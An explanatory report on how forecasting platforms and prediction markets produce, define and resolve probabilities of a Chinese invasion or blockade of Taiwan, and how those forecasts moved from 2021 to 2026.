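# How forecasting platforms price a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan

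## How the platforms produce a number

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people, roughly 160 kilometres off the coast of China. It has had a separate government since 1949, when the losing side in the Chinese civil war retreated there, and its people now elect their own president and parliament. The People's Republic of China has never governed the island but considers it Chinese territory. According to the background to *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island*, a question on the Forecasting Initiative of RAND, an American research institute, China says it seeks peaceful reunification, but it has vowed to bring Taiwan back "by any means necessary" and has threatened to invade if the island declares independence. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have held drills around Taiwan since the Democratic Progressive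 Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, won a third presidential term in a row in 2024. People who work on AI follow the dispute because factories in Taiwan, chiefly those of the company TSMC, make most of the world's most advanced chips, which AI developers need to train and run their models.

Several websites publish a running estimate of the chance that China will invade or blockade Taiwan. Metaculus, Good Judgment and the RAND Forecasting Initiative ask people for probabilities and combine the answers. Polymarket and Manifold let people trade shares that pay out if the event happens, and readers commonly treat the price as a probability.

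### Asking people for probabilities

On Metaculus, anyone can register, enter a probability and change it at any time until the question closes. The site combines these forecasts into a single figure, the community prediction. It keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest (n = 1) to newest, and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. The community prediction is the weighted median, the value with half the total weight on either side. The site excludes forecasts by bots from this calculation by default.

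The median limits the effect of any one extreme forecast, and the weights give recent forecasts more influence. On a question with N forecasters, about √N of them have to enter or revise a forecast before the community prediction moves much. The main Metaculus invasion question had 886 forecasters in November 2025, so about 30 people could shift its community prediction. If all 886 had held an active forecast for the same deadline, the latest 30 would have carried roughly two-fifths of the weight.

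Metaculus also withdraws a forecast by default after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. For a question open from May 2022 to January 2035, that is about 15 months. The community prediction can therefore move without anyone changing their mind. In Metaculus's example, three forecasters at 80%, 60% and 20% have a median of 60%, which drops to 50% when the person at 60% withdraws. A small change on a Taiwan question with few forecasters may likewise be due only to withdrawn forecasts.

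Nobody stakes money on these forecasts. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, people compete for places on yearly leaderboards, for medals and, in some tournaments, for cash. The points themselves, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, depend on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question the basic version, the Baseline score, works out as

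100 × (1 + log₂ q),

where q is that probability. A forecast of 50% earns zero either way. Suppose that one forecaster gives an invasion 10% and another gives it 1%. If no invasion comes, they score +85 and +99. If one does come, they score −232 and −564. The bolder forecaster stands to gain 14 points and to lose 332, so 1% is the better choice of the two only for someone who puts the true chance below about 4%. The scoring rule is "proper": on average, people do best by entering what they really believe. A second measure, the Peer score, compares each person with everyone else on the question, and Metaculus averages both over the question's whole life. Someone who forecasts on a 2035 deadline may wait until 2035 for the final tally.

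Good Judgment is more selective. The company grew out of a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015. The team called roughly the most accurate 2% of its participants superforecasters, and the company still selects people by their record. Superforecasters have a reputation to protect, and some do paid work for clients. In the tournament, the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records. They then pushed the average towards 0% or 100%, reasoning that each person had only part of the available evidence. For a rare event, this last step lowers an already low forecast.

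The same company runs Good Judgment Open, a public site where anyone can forecast without pay. Its crowd forecast is the median of participants' recent forecasts. A figure from "Good Judgment" therefore needs a label identifying which of the two crowds produced it.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, formerly INFER, also publishes a forecast from an open crowd, but its Taiwan question always covers the next six months instead of running to a fixed deadline. A forecast made on 1 March runs to 1 September, and one made on 1 April runs to 1 October. With a fixed deadline, a forecast can fall simply because less time remains for the event to happen, an effect called time decay. The rolling window avoids this, so the forecast is easier to follow from month to month. However, it combines an invasion, a blockade and any other attack on the main island into one number.

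Both open sites score forecasters' accuracy with Brier-type scores. A Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. In the version that counts both Yes and No, a 5% forecast scores 0.005 if the event does not happen and 1.805 if it does. RAND Forecasting Initiative score pages list a "Relative Brier Score", which compares a forecaster's result with the rest of the crowd's. The worst possible Brier score is 2, whereas the logarithmic penalty on Metaculus keeps growing as a wrong forecast nears certainty. It reaches −897 if an event happens after a forecast of 0.1%, the lowest the site allows. Both rules reward honest forecasts, but Metaculus penalizes overconfidence far more heavily.

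### Letting people trade

Traders set the prices on Polymarket by posting offers to buy or sell shares, which the site matches. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise; a No share does the reverse. A new market has no price until offers for the two kinds of share add up to a dollar, for example when one person offers 60 cents for a Yes share and another offers 40 cents for a No share. The system then takes the dollar and creates one share of each kind.

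The percentage on the screen is usually the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. If the best buyer offers 34 cents and the best seller asks 40, Polymarket displays 37%, even though nobody can trade at 37 cents at that moment. If the gap exceeds 10 cents, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old. The displayed percentage for a contract that rarely trades can therefore be well above or below any price currently available to traders.

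Polymarket traders can lose real money, and for unlikely events the two sides risk very different amounts. At a price of 7 cents, a buyer of Yes risks 7 cents to win 93. The buyer of No ties up 93 cents to win 7, a return of about 7.5% if nothing happens before the deadline. Two of the site's policies reduce the cost of waiting. As of November 2026, Polymarket charges no trading fees on geopolitical markets, and it pays holders 4% a year on positions in certain long-running markets. Its published list of those markets did not include Taiwan in March 2026, but Struct's *Earn 4% Markets*, a listing of Polymarket contracts, included the end-2026 invasion contract in April. These prices mostly exclude American money. According to River Markets, a website that covers trading platforms, Polymarket's global exchange is closed to US persons, who have a separate US version.

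Manifold is also a market, but it uses a play currency called mana (Ṁ). New users start with Ṁ1,000. They trade mainly against an automated pool, whose price rises as people buy Yes and falls as they buy No. Users who bet badly lose mana and standing on the site. Under a rule set by its creator, Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* resolves the same way as the matching Metaculus question. The event and deadline are therefore the same on both sites, so any gap between the two figures must come from differences in the people forecasting, their incentives or the way each site combines their views.

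Kalshi, the best-known prediction market under US regulation, has no such contract, and as of 5 December 2026 it is not allowed to list one. Its regulator is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), whose Rule 40.11 covers contracts on war. Kalshi's *Prohibited Markets* cites that rule and says the company will not list such contracts. The law firm Cahill (2026) describes the rule as a flat ban on five kinds of contract. The statute behind it is less strict. In the text quoted by the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, the CFTC "may determine" that a war contract is contrary to the public interest, so it could decide otherwise. O'Boyle (2026) reported in March that Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, called war contracts illegal, while the company's official position was that they "would not by themselves be illegal".

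*The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a rule the CFTC approved on 4 December 2026 replaces blanket bans with a public-interest test. The agency will first ask whether a contract involves war or another listed activity, and then whether it is against the public interest. A review can last up to 90 days, and the rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, according to *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (CoinLab, 2026). The earliest it could take effect is therefore February 2027. A regulated Taiwan contract would then be possible in principle, though the CFTC could still block it and Kalshi has said it does not want one.

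### The main questions

The Metaculus user casens (2022) wrote the longest-running of the current questions, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, which takes a separate probability for each of several deadlines. A companion group of questions, Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023), has drawn far fewer forecasters. It had 90 in November 2025, so by the square-root rule nine or ten people could move its figure noticeably.

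The invasion group also belongs to Metaculus' series *The Taiwan Tinderbox*, which began on 30 March 2024 and covers US–China tension, nuclear risk and the supply of chips for frontier AI. James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and AI governance experts at the Center for a New American Security advised on the questions. The series has no prize pool, whereas Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* offered $10,000 to forecasters on the same site.

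Polymarket runs a series of separate contracts instead of a standing question of this kind. Each contract has its own end date, and Polymarket opens new ones as the old ones expire. The trading volumes below come from Struct, which publishes data on Polymarket.

| Platform | Event | Opened | Deadline | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Full-scale invasion | 6 May 2022 | 2025 (resolved No), 2026, 2028, 2030, 2035 | 886 forecasters (Nov 2025) |
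| Metaculus | Full-scale blockade | 7 May 2023 | 2025 (resolved No), 2030, 2035 | 90 forecasters (Nov 2025) |
| Polymarket | Invasion | – | 31 December 2025 | $15 million; 15,185 traders (final) |
| Polymarket | Invasion | – | 30 June 2026 | $11.3 million (June 2026) |
| Polymarket | Invasion | – | End of 2026 | $73.3 million (June 2026) |
| Polymarket | Blockade | – | 30 June 2026 | $1.52 million (June 2026) |
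| Polymarket | Blockade | – | End of 2026 | $19,100 (June 2026) |
| Polymarket | China–Taiwan military clash | – | Before 2027 | $2.12 million (June 2026) |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Invasion, blockade or attack | – | Next six months, rolling | – |
| Manifold | Full-scale invasion | – | Before 2030 | About 1,000 traders (2026) |

On Metaculus, "by 2026" means before 1 January 2026, a year earlier than Polymarket's "end of 2026". The Metaculus equivalent of the Polymarket contract would be "by 2027", which is not among the group's deadlines. As of June 2026, trading in the end-2026 invasion contract was nearly 4,000 times the $19,100 traded in the blockade contract for the same year, so the blockade price deserves little weight.

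### Turning a deadline into a yearly rate

Since the deadlines rarely match, a raw comparison of percentages misleads. The usual remedy is to convert each forecast into an annual rate, the constant yearly chance that would produce it. If the chance of an invasion is h every year, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − h)^n. That has to equal 1 − p, where p is the forecast probability and n the number of years left, which gives

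h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

If a forecast gives a 30% chance of invasion with 4.5 years to go, the chance of no invasion is 0.7. Since 0.7^(1/4.5) is about 0.924, the annual rate is about 7.6%. Dividing 30 by 4.5 gives 6.7%, which is too low because the later years count only if the earlier ones pass without an invasion. By the same formula, a 2% chance over six months corresponds to about 4% a year.

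It also shows how much time decay to expect. If a year passes without an invasion and nobody's view of the danger changes, the 30% forecast should fall to about 24%. If it stays at 30%, the implied risk per year has risen.

All this assumes a constant rate, and there is a particular reason to doubt that for Taiwan. In 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi Jinping had told the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027. That doesn't mean Xi has decided to attack, but a forecaster who takes the date seriously might think the risk is low before 2027 and much higher from then on. Suppose that in mid-2025 a forecaster put the risk at 2% a year until the end of 2026 and 10.3% a year for the next three years. The total risk by 2030 would still be 30%, but the risk by the end of 2026 would be only 3%, compared with about 11% at a constant rate. A low price on a 2026 contract can therefore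 be consistent with a high forecast for 2030.

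## What counts as an invasion or a blockade

Annual rates make forecasts with different deadlines comparable, but they don't correct for differences in the event being forecast. If the PLA seized Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island a few kilometres off the Chinese coast, and went no further, Polymarket's invasion contract should resolve Yes, while the Metaculus invasion question should stay open. The two have almost the same headline but different resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a question resolves Yes or No.

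### The invasion rules

Metaculus counts an invasion only if the PLA has "deployed" at least 1,000 personnel to Taiwan with the aim of bringing the main island under Beijing's rule. This is the core clause of its criteria, as quoted by a user in the comments on Manifold. The clause also applies to Manifold's pre-2030 market, which copies the Metaculus result. When a Manifold user asked whether a massive, successful blockade would count, the market's creator told the user to ask on Metaculus.

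Polymarket's rule sets no minimum number of troops. Struct's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?* reproduces the rule, under which the contract pays Yes if China begins an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion" of Taiwan. Among the islands under Taipei's administration, only inhabited ones qualify. Kinmen and Matsu clearly do. Pratas, in the South China Sea, is less clear because it has a Taiwanese garrison but no permanent civilian population, and the rule does not define "inhabited". The end-2027 contract, also listed by Struct, has the same rule.

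The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question covered invasions, blockades and attacks, but only those against the main island. An invasion meant trying to land on, occupy or capture the island, and a blockade meant trying to cut Taiwan off from the rest of the world with ships or planes. Failed attempts counted as invasions or blockades. An attack meant that the PLA used weapons and hit a target on the main island; cyberattacks did not count. The initiative covered smaller islands separately in *Will Chinese security or paramilitary forces take possession of any island* (2022), where Chinese forces had to hold an island for more than 24 hours. The initiative has since closed, and its site is now a read-only archive.

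Questions with similar titles can have different rules, even on the same site. Manifold's *Will China invade Taiwan before 2027* requires a "large-scale, sustained military operation" rather than following Metaculus, and it doesn't specify a number of troops.

### Blockade, quarantine and drill

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Blockade* describes a blockade as halting all shipping and flights, and a quarantine as aimed only at ships suspected of carrying contraband. Von Sydow's *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (2024), written for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, reviews a decade of published scenarios, which vary widely. In the mildest, China screens and diverts sensitive cargo without trying to strangle Taiwan's economy. In the harshest, drawn from the PLA's own texts, the blockade includes missile strikes, air strikes and naval raids.

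Whether other countries regard the operation as an act of war affects whether they can justify intervening. China therefore has a reason to present even a severe restriction as law enforcement, so its description is not enough to establish what has happened.

Chinese drills can be hard to distinguish from a blockade. According to ASPI, Chinese forces took four days to encircle Taiwan in their 2022 exercises, two days in 2023 and less than 24 hours in 2024. Ships on a drill can therefore take up much the same positions as ships on a blockade, and the practical difference is whether they turn traffic back.

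Polymarket's *Will China blockade Taiwan by in 2026?* resolves Yes only if China uses force or the threat of it to prevent normal foreign commercial traffic through the main island's chief ports or airports for at least 24 hours. Sanctions, customs delays, GPS jamming and the seizure of a single ship do not count on their own. Closures caused by weather and shipping companies' decisions to reroute without Chinese enforcement do not count either. Drills are excluded only if they "do not actively stop" foreign ships or aircraft and do not materially deny access. A drill that turned foreign ships away for two days could therefore count as a blockade.

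Manifold's *China blockades Taiwan in 2025?* required Chinese forces to physically prevent ships from reaching any of five named ports, and at least one listed source, such as Reuters or Taiwan's defence ministry, to confirm a "blockade". Drills that met both conditions counted. Failed blockades also counted if the attempt "met the criteria", even though one of the criteria was that ships could not get through.

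The Metaculus question is about a "full-scale" blockade. A separate Metaculus question by will_aldred, *Will China impose a customs quarantine on Taiwan before the following years?*, covers selective controls, so a quarantine alone presumably falls short of "full-scale". The blockade question's title does not specify how long the blockade must last or how much traffic it must stop.

| Question | What has to happen | Where | Does a failed attempt count? |
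|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, invasion | PLA deploys at least 1,000 personnel to bring the main island under Beijing's rule | Taiwan, with the main island as the aim | Only if the troops count as "deployed" |
| Polymarket, invasion | China begins an offensive intended to control territory | Main island or any inhabited island | Yes |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, combined | PLA invades, blockades or attacks | Main island | Yes for invasion and blockade; an attack must hit a target |
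| Polymarket, blockade | Force or threat prevents normal foreign commercial traffic for at least 24 hours | Main island, whole or part | No |
| Manifold, 2025 blockade | Chinese forces keep ships from a main port, and a listed source confirms a "blockade" | Five named ports on the main island | Yes on paper, but the wording is circular |

### Six cases

The results below come from applying the rules literally to six possible events. "Unclear" means a reasonable person could argue for either answer from the wording.

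| Event | Metaculus invasion | Polymarket invasion | RAND combined | Polymarket blockade | Manifold 2025 blockade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA seizes Kinmen and stops there | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Taiwan sinks a landing force on its way to the main island | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Missiles hit the main island, with no landing | No | Unclear | Yes | No, unless they close ports or airports | No, unless they close a port |
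| Coast guard inspects ships and turns some back | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Two-day drill closes the main ports | No | No | Unclear | Yes, if forces turn foreign ships away | Yes, if a listed source confirms a "blockade" |
| Taipei surrenders under a blockade and PLA troops land unopposed | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if it lasted 24 hours | Yes, if a listed source confirms a "blockade" |

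If a Chinese landing force were sunk in the strait, almost anyone would call the attempt an invasion. It would also fit the headline of the Metaculus question, which is about whether China will "launch" one. But if fewer than 1,000 soldiers got ashore, whoever resolves the question would have to decide whether those lost in the strait had been "deployed to Taiwan".

Under Polymarket's rule, whether missile strikes count as an invasion depends on their purpose. Strikes meant to punish Taipei do not count, but identical strikes meant to clear the way for a landing could count from the first hour. Polymarket has had separate contracts on a "military encounter" for lesser fighting. Under the 2025 version, which Struct reproduces, missile strikes and exchanges of gunfire between the two militaries counted. Warning shots did not, nor did missiles that only passed overhead or fell in territorial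 waters. Ramming counted if it put a hole in a military ship's hull. The contract treated China's coast guard, but not Taiwan's, as part of the military, so a collision between vessels of the two coast guards would not have counted.

The coast guard also complicates the RAND question, which named the PLA, because China's coast guard belongs to the People's Armed Police, a separate force under the same high command. Whichever force ran it, a quarantine that let most ships through would not have cut Taiwan off.

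A Taiwanese surrender under blockade is the hardest case to classify, because China would have achieved everything an invasion is meant to achieve. If at least 1,000 PLA soldiers then arrived to take over, that would seem to satisfy the core Metaculus clause, though it would be hard to call their arrival an "invasion". On Polymarket, one trader could argue that a blockade meant to force surrender is itself an offensive intended to establish control, and another could reply that the site has a separate contract for blockades.

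Apart from an unopposed takeover, any event that meets Metaculus's definition of an invasion also meets Polymarket's, so Polymarket's probability for the same deadline should be at least as high. Polymarket's and RAND's forecasts can't be ordered this way, because the loss of Kinmen counts only on Polymarket, and a punitive missile strike on Taipei counted for RAND but probably would not count on Polymarket.

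### Who decides a disputed Polymarket contract

Polymarket lets its users settle most markets. Anyone can propose a result by posting a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to dispute it by posting the same amount. A first dispute leads to a new proposal. If someone disputes that one too, holders of UMA, the token of a separate blockchain project, decide the outcome. They have 24 to 48 hours to debate the evidence and about two days to vote. The full procedure takes four to six days.

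The bond is tiny compared with the $73.3 million traded on the end-2026 invasion contract by June, so it would not deter anyone with a large position from forcing a vote. Timing could be a bigger problem. If someone proposed Yes on the morning of the first missile strikes, token holders might have less than a week to decide whether China meant to take territory. They could reject the proposal as premature. The proposer would then lose the bond, but someone could propose Yes again later.

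Under the invasion rule, official confirmation by China, Taiwan, the United Nations or any permanent member of the Security Council counts as evidence, as does a consensus of credible reporting. The United States and China are both permanent members, but the rule does not specify which government's account prevails if Washington announces an invasion and Beijing calls the same operation policing.

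Polymarket can also publish "additional context" to a contract before any vote. Under its procedure, such a note cannot change the question's "fundamental intent", and UMA voters should take it into account. The company used this power in January 2026 on a set of contracts about whether the United States would invade Venezuela. Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?*, a listing of those contracts, gives the rule. Its central phrase, "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion" of the country, is identical to the one in the Taiwan contract apart from the country names.

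On 3 January US special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The raid killed 75 people, according to Quartz, and President Trump said the United States would "run" Venezuela. The argument for resolving Polymarket's Venezuela invasion market as Yes was that this showed an intent to control the country. Polymarket said Trump's remark alone did not make a "snatch-and-extract mission" an invasion. The price of Yes fell below 5%. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’* reports that at least one trader held a position that would have been worth nearly half a million dollars if the market had resolved Yes. Accrue lists the most heavily traded contract, for 31 January, as resolved with Yes at zero. A separate contract on whether US forces would be in Venezuela resolved Yes.

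The wording of the Venezuela contracts gave good support to Polymarket's ruling, since the troops left quickly and held no ground. The ruling suggests that a Chinese raid to capture the president in Taipei would not count as an invasion if the troops then withdrew, even if Beijing announced that it now governed Taiwan. Under the RAND question, the same raid would probably have counted as either an attack or an attempt to land. The precedent does not bind UMA voters, though. The Taiwan contract also accepts official confirmation from several governments, whereas the Venezuela contracts relied only on a consensus of credible sources, and that difference could matter.

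Other disputes have raised doubts about the voting system. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a $345 million contract on a peace deal with Iran stalled in June 2026 because it was unclear whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent". The case raised concern about the influence of large holders of UMA. A lawsuit the following month alleged that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth is open to manipulation, according to Vigna (2026) in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*. A Yes share in a Taiwan contract is therefore partly a bet on how the token holders will read the rule. Their reading would matter far more for a move on a small island than for a landing by 100,000 troops, which would leave little to dispute.

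### Objections to the rules

The Metaculus and Polymarket invasion rules both depend on intent, which is hard to verify. This is mainly a problem for smaller operations, since the purpose of a large assault on the main island would be obvious. Good Judgment Open avoided the problem in *Before 1 January 2026, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic* (2024) by asking whether Taiwan would publicly accuse China of landing military personnel on Pratas without authorization. Anyone can check whether a government has made a public accusation. But Taipei might keep quiet about a real landing to avoid escalation, and the question would then resolve as No.

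A related complaint is that one headline covers very different events. Two Metaculus questions suggest how much this could matter. In October 2025, the community prediction for *Will China occupy Kinmen or Matsu before 2028?* (Cato, 2024) was 38%, a rough number because the question had only 45 forecasters. In November, Metaculus's figure for a full-scale invasion by the same deadline, on a question by casens, was 10%. Polymarket's price includes some outcomes in which no soldier goes near the main island, so it is not the chance of an assault there.

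The obvious remedy is to separate the events, as Manifold's *Taiwan-China Potential Conflict* does. Traders bet on which of five events, ranging from a quarantine of an outlying island to an invasion, will come first before 2029. If two start at about the same time and the order is unclear, the more severe one wins. The design is sensible, but the market had attracted only five traders and Ṁ48 of trading, so its percentages are almost uninformative.

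Platforms also clarify rules after forecasting has begun. Good Judgment Open's *Will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic of China* (2021) asked about Chinese military aircraft flying over the main island or its territorial waters. On 5 August 2022, more than nine months after the question opened and less than four weeks before it closed, the site added a note that drones counted as aircraft. This made the event likelier than it had been for anyone who had considered only crewed planes. The question resolved No, so the note did not change the result, and adding it was better than leaving the point open until a drone appeared. On a market, such a note immediately costs some people money, as holders of Yes shares in the Venezuela contracts found.

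Precise thresholds set in advance can exclude a real blockade. An early draft of Manifold's 2025 blockade rule required traffic to fall by at least half at three or more ports, with interference within 50 nautical miles of the coast. One user asked what would happen at 51 miles. The market's creator, SG, dropped the thresholds, arguing that a real blockade should not be excluded on a technicality such as lasting 23 hours. Polymarket's 24-hour minimum would exclude such a blockade. Another user worried that a single intercepted ship might count, and SG replied that the *New York Times* would not call that a blockade.

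A real drill tested the rule on 29 December 2025, when the PLA began Justice Mission–2025 around Taiwan. The exercise combined air and naval manoeuvres with what Walberg, in *Justice Mission–2025*, describes as a coordinated propaganda campaign. Users of the Manifold market cited Reuters reports that the drills affected 11 of Taipei's 14 flight routes and stopped flights to Kinmen and Matsu, though no airline had cancelled an international flight. One user saw a "non-trivial case for YES" but doubted that any ship would try to sail through and be physically stopped, and news outlets were describing the blockade as simulated. The market resolved No on 6 January 2026. SG's reliance on the press worked here, but it makes the outcome depend on how editors describe an operation, which China can influence by calling it an exercise or a customs inspection.

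The most serious objection to strict rules is that they miss the likelier forms of coercion. The Institute for the Study of War's *From Coercion to Capitulation* argues that the American debate concentrates on invasion and largely ignores a likelier campaign, already partly under way, to bring Taiwan under Beijing's control without an invasion. In a 2022 survey that von Sydow cites, 52% of 64 China specialists thought it likely or very likely that China would use force short of invasion within ten years, and 8% said the same of an invasion.

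A narrow question about invasion can be valid, and a low forecast on it is compatible with a high risk of something else. Coercion has no clear starting point, so it is hard to write a fair rule for resolving questions about it. Few people forecast on the questions that cover milder events. In November 2024, will_aldred's question about a customs quarantine had only 11 forecasters, and the forecast was 29% before 2030 and 43% before 2035.

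## How the forecasts moved from 2021 to 2026

In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a Senate committee that the threat of a Chinese attempt to invade Taiwan was "manifest" in the next six years, a period ending in March 2027. Davidson gave no probability, but people kept citing the date, and other officials and scholars soon offered their own. Von Sydow collects the best-known of these dates.

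| Who | Year | Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Davidson, US admiral | 2021 | Threat of invasion "manifest" in the next six years | Open until March 2027 |
| Chiu Kuo-cheng, Taiwan's defence minister | 2021 | China able to invade by 2025 | About capability only |
| Robert O'Brien, former US national security adviser | 2021 | Invasion within two years | Date passed |
| Mike Gilday, US admiral | 2022 | Window for invasion could open in 2022 or 2023 | Dates passed |
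| Oriana Skylar Mastro, US scholar | 2022 | "100% chance of some sort of use of force" within five years | Open until 2027 |
| Mike Minihan, US general | 2023 | "Gut" feeling that the US would be at war with China in 2025 | Date passed |
| Robert O'Brien | 2023 | Invasion could come within two years | Date passed |
| Matt Pottinger, former US deputy national security adviser | 2023 | More than 50% chance of invasion within ten years | Open until 2033 |

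A passed date does not always mean a forecast failed, since Gilday spoke of what could happen and Chiu only of what the PLA would be able to do. Von Sydow concludes that the growing alarm came more from the changing military balance than from any agreement that China meant to attack. Mastro gave a probability of 100%, but people could easily disagree about what counts as "some sort of use of force." Pottinger's claim is the easiest to compare with the platforms' numbers, since a chance of more than 50% over ten years means an annual rate above 6.7%.

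Academics also gave high numbers in a 2023 survey of international relations experts, which von Sydow cites. The median answer put the chance that China would use force against Taiwan within a year at 10–19%. In August 2023, the crowd forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative was 0.35% for an invasion, blockade or attack in the next six months, or about 0.7% a year. "Use of force" covers more than the RAND question did, including the seizure of a small island, but that can hardly explain all of a gap of at least fourteen to one.

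### Six superforecasters in July 2021

Four months after Davidson's warning, Chivers (2021) reported six anonymous superforecasters' estimates of the chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people before 2026. The estimates ranged from 8% to 23%, with a median of 14%. Over the remaining four and a half years, that median is equivalent to about 3.3% a year.

The forecasters began with the base rate, or how often such an event has happened in the past. China had not invaded Taiwan in the roughly 70 years since 1949, which is fourteen five-year periods. If the chance of an invasion had been 50% in each period, the chance of no invasion in all fourteen would have been 0.5^14, or about one in 16,000. One forecaster concluded that the probability for the next five years had to be below 50%.

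That conclusion is weak because fourteen quiet periods are compatible with almost any modest probability. If the chance of the event is 14% per period, the chance of fourteen quiet periods is about 12%; at 5%, it is nearly half. The record also doesn't match the question. China never invaded the main island, but fighting over smaller islands in the 1950s killed hundreds of people, so the event the superforecasters were estimating had happened before.

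The rest of the estimate came from judgement about how the situation had changed. China's armed forces were catching up with America's, Taiwan had bought expensive equipment that would not survive the opening missile barrage, and the American public might not support a war. But China could wait, and each Chinese leader had a reason to leave such a risky venture to a successor. China also had reason to wait because the group expected its chances of winning to improve. The median forecast of a Chinese victory was 57% if war broke out before 2026 and 66% if it broke out between 2031 and 2035. The group put the chance that the United States would come to Taiwan's aid at 83%.

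The period ended without such a conflict. Metaculus (2025) had a question on the same event with the same deadline, and its community prediction stood at 1% in 2025, probably in the autumn. That figure is consistent with the superforecasters' 14% estimate from 2021, because at an annual rate of 3.3%, the probability with three or four months left would be about 1%.

### Pelosi's visit in August 2022

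Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taipei on 2 August 2022. According to the journalist Daniel Flitton of the Lowy Institute, China fired missiles and sent fighter jets and warships around the island in what it called exercises, before the activity subsided.

Before Pelosi's trip, some forecasters were predicting whether it would happen. Good Judgment Open's *When will Speaker Nancy Pelosi officially announce that she will visit* (2022) opened on 23 July and drew 38 forecasters, who had settled on the right period by the time it closed on the day she landed. Polymarket also had a contract on the trip, with 19 traders according to Struct's *Will Nancy Pelosi visit Taiwan before September 2022?*. Forecasters already saw some risk to small islands. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will China seize control of any Taiwanese-occupied feature* gives a final forecast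 of 6% for an earlier round of that question, which covered the South China Sea and ran from August 2021 to March 2022.

The most useful number from the aftermath of Pelosi's visit is the 3.55% crowd forecast on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will China execute an acknowledged national military attack* (2022), recorded on 17 August, two weeks after she left. The question always covered the next six months, so the forecast wasn't low because a deadline was approaching. It corresponds to an annual rate of about 7%, but it covered attacks on Taiwan, India or Vietnam, and only those for which Beijing officially claimed responsibility. The probability for Taiwan alone must have been lower.

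Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* (2022) is less informative, although the site opened it on 5 August, in the middle of the crisis. A single death among either side's military or law enforcement would have been enough for a Yes. The crowd's final forecast was 0.68% on 1 January 2023, but by then the question's period had ended without a death, so the forecast should have been close to zero whatever people had feared in August.

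The forecast on Good Judgment Open's older question about Chinese military aircraft over Taiwan was still 21% at its deadline on 1 September. Perhaps some users had not returned to update their forecasts. Others may have wondered whether an event in August already counted, especially after the site's note about drones.

These closing figures cannot show how far the forecasts jumped in the first days of August. Econbrowser's *Military Conflict and Economic Warfare, China-Taiwan* (2022) includes press-based indices of geopolitical risk, but they cannot show the jump either. The post appeared in August, before a monthly index could reflect a full month's reaction to the visit. The indices' recent peaks for both China and Taiwan were in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine.

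### Metaculus from 2022 to 2025

Community predictions fall close to zero as a deadline approaches. Metaculus' *In 2023 will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan?* ended at 0.1%. In December 2024, the predictions were 1% for an invasion and 0.5% for a blockade by New Year, only weeks away. All three questions resolved No.

The scores that Metaculus published afterwards are more informative than the closing forecasts because they also reflect earlier forecasts. The community's Baseline score on the "by 2025" part of the casens invasion question was 90.6, the same as someone would have earned by forecasting 6% every day. Since the community forecast finished near zero, it must have been above 6% for part of the time. If it fell steadily from the opening in May 2022, it began at around 12%, an annual rate of about 5%. By the same reasoning, the score of 97.2 on the 2023 question implies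 about 4% for that year. These estimates are rough, and a brief spike would barely affect them. They put the usual level in 2022 and 2023 near the superforecasters' 3.3%, even though the Metaculus questions covered a narrower event.

Levels for the later deadlines are available directly. The dates below are approximate.

| Metaculus question | December 2024 | July 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
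| Invasion by 2026 | – | 5% | 0.4% |
| Invasion by 2028 | – | 20% | 10% |
| Invasion by 2030 | 25% | 30% | – |
| Invasion by 2035 | 35% | 41% | – |
| Blockade by 2030 | 30% | – | 40% |
| Blockade by 2035 | 50% | – | 70% |

The invasion figures were still 25% and 35% in about February 2025, so the rise to 30% and 41% came in the spring or early summer. The rise was larger than it looks, because the forecast for 2030 would have fallen from 25% to about 23% by July if nobody's view of the danger had changed, since less time remained. The annual rate up to 2030 rose from 5.6% to 7.6%.

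Sentinel, a group of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, gave an even higher estimate in March 2025, a 43% chance of an attempted invasion by 2030. Its members' forecasts ranged from 20% to 70%. Sentinel's criterion is easier to meet than Metaculus's, because a landing force that sank in the strait would count as an attempt.

By November the direction had changed, at least for the nearer deadline. The forecast for an invasion by 2028 had halved to 10%, while the shorter time remaining would by itself have lowered it only to about 17%. No single event stands out as the cause. Metaculus had added the 2026 and 2028 deadlines only that year, and the first people to forecast on them may have guessed too high.

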